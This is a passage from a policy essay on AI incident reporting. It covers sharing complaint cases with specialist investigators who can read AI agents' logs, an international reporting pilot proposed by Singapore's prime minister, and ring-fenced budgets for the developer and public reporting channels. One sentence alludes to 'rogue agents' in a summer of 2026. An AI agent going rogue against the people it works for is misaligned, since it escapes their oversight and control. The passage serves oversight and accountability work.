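A small agency, such as a local equality body, may recognise discrimination immediately but have nobody who can read an AI agent's logs. With a shared form and case number, it could pass the technical work to a specialist investigator and keep dealing with the complainant itself. Countries could pool lessons in a similar way. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents so that lessons from serious cases would reach other countries and companies (AsiaOne,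 *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

People on each side may also fear that the other side's priorities will take the money. A single office with one budget could easily spend it on rogue agents after a summer like that of 2026, or on complaints after a scandal like Robodebt. California's law already favors developers' reports, because Cal OES can legally leave the public's reports unread when it is short of staff. A legislature could give each channel its own minimum budget for staff and require the office to publish how many reports from each it has read. The two channels could still share the database, the technical experts and the power to demand logs.
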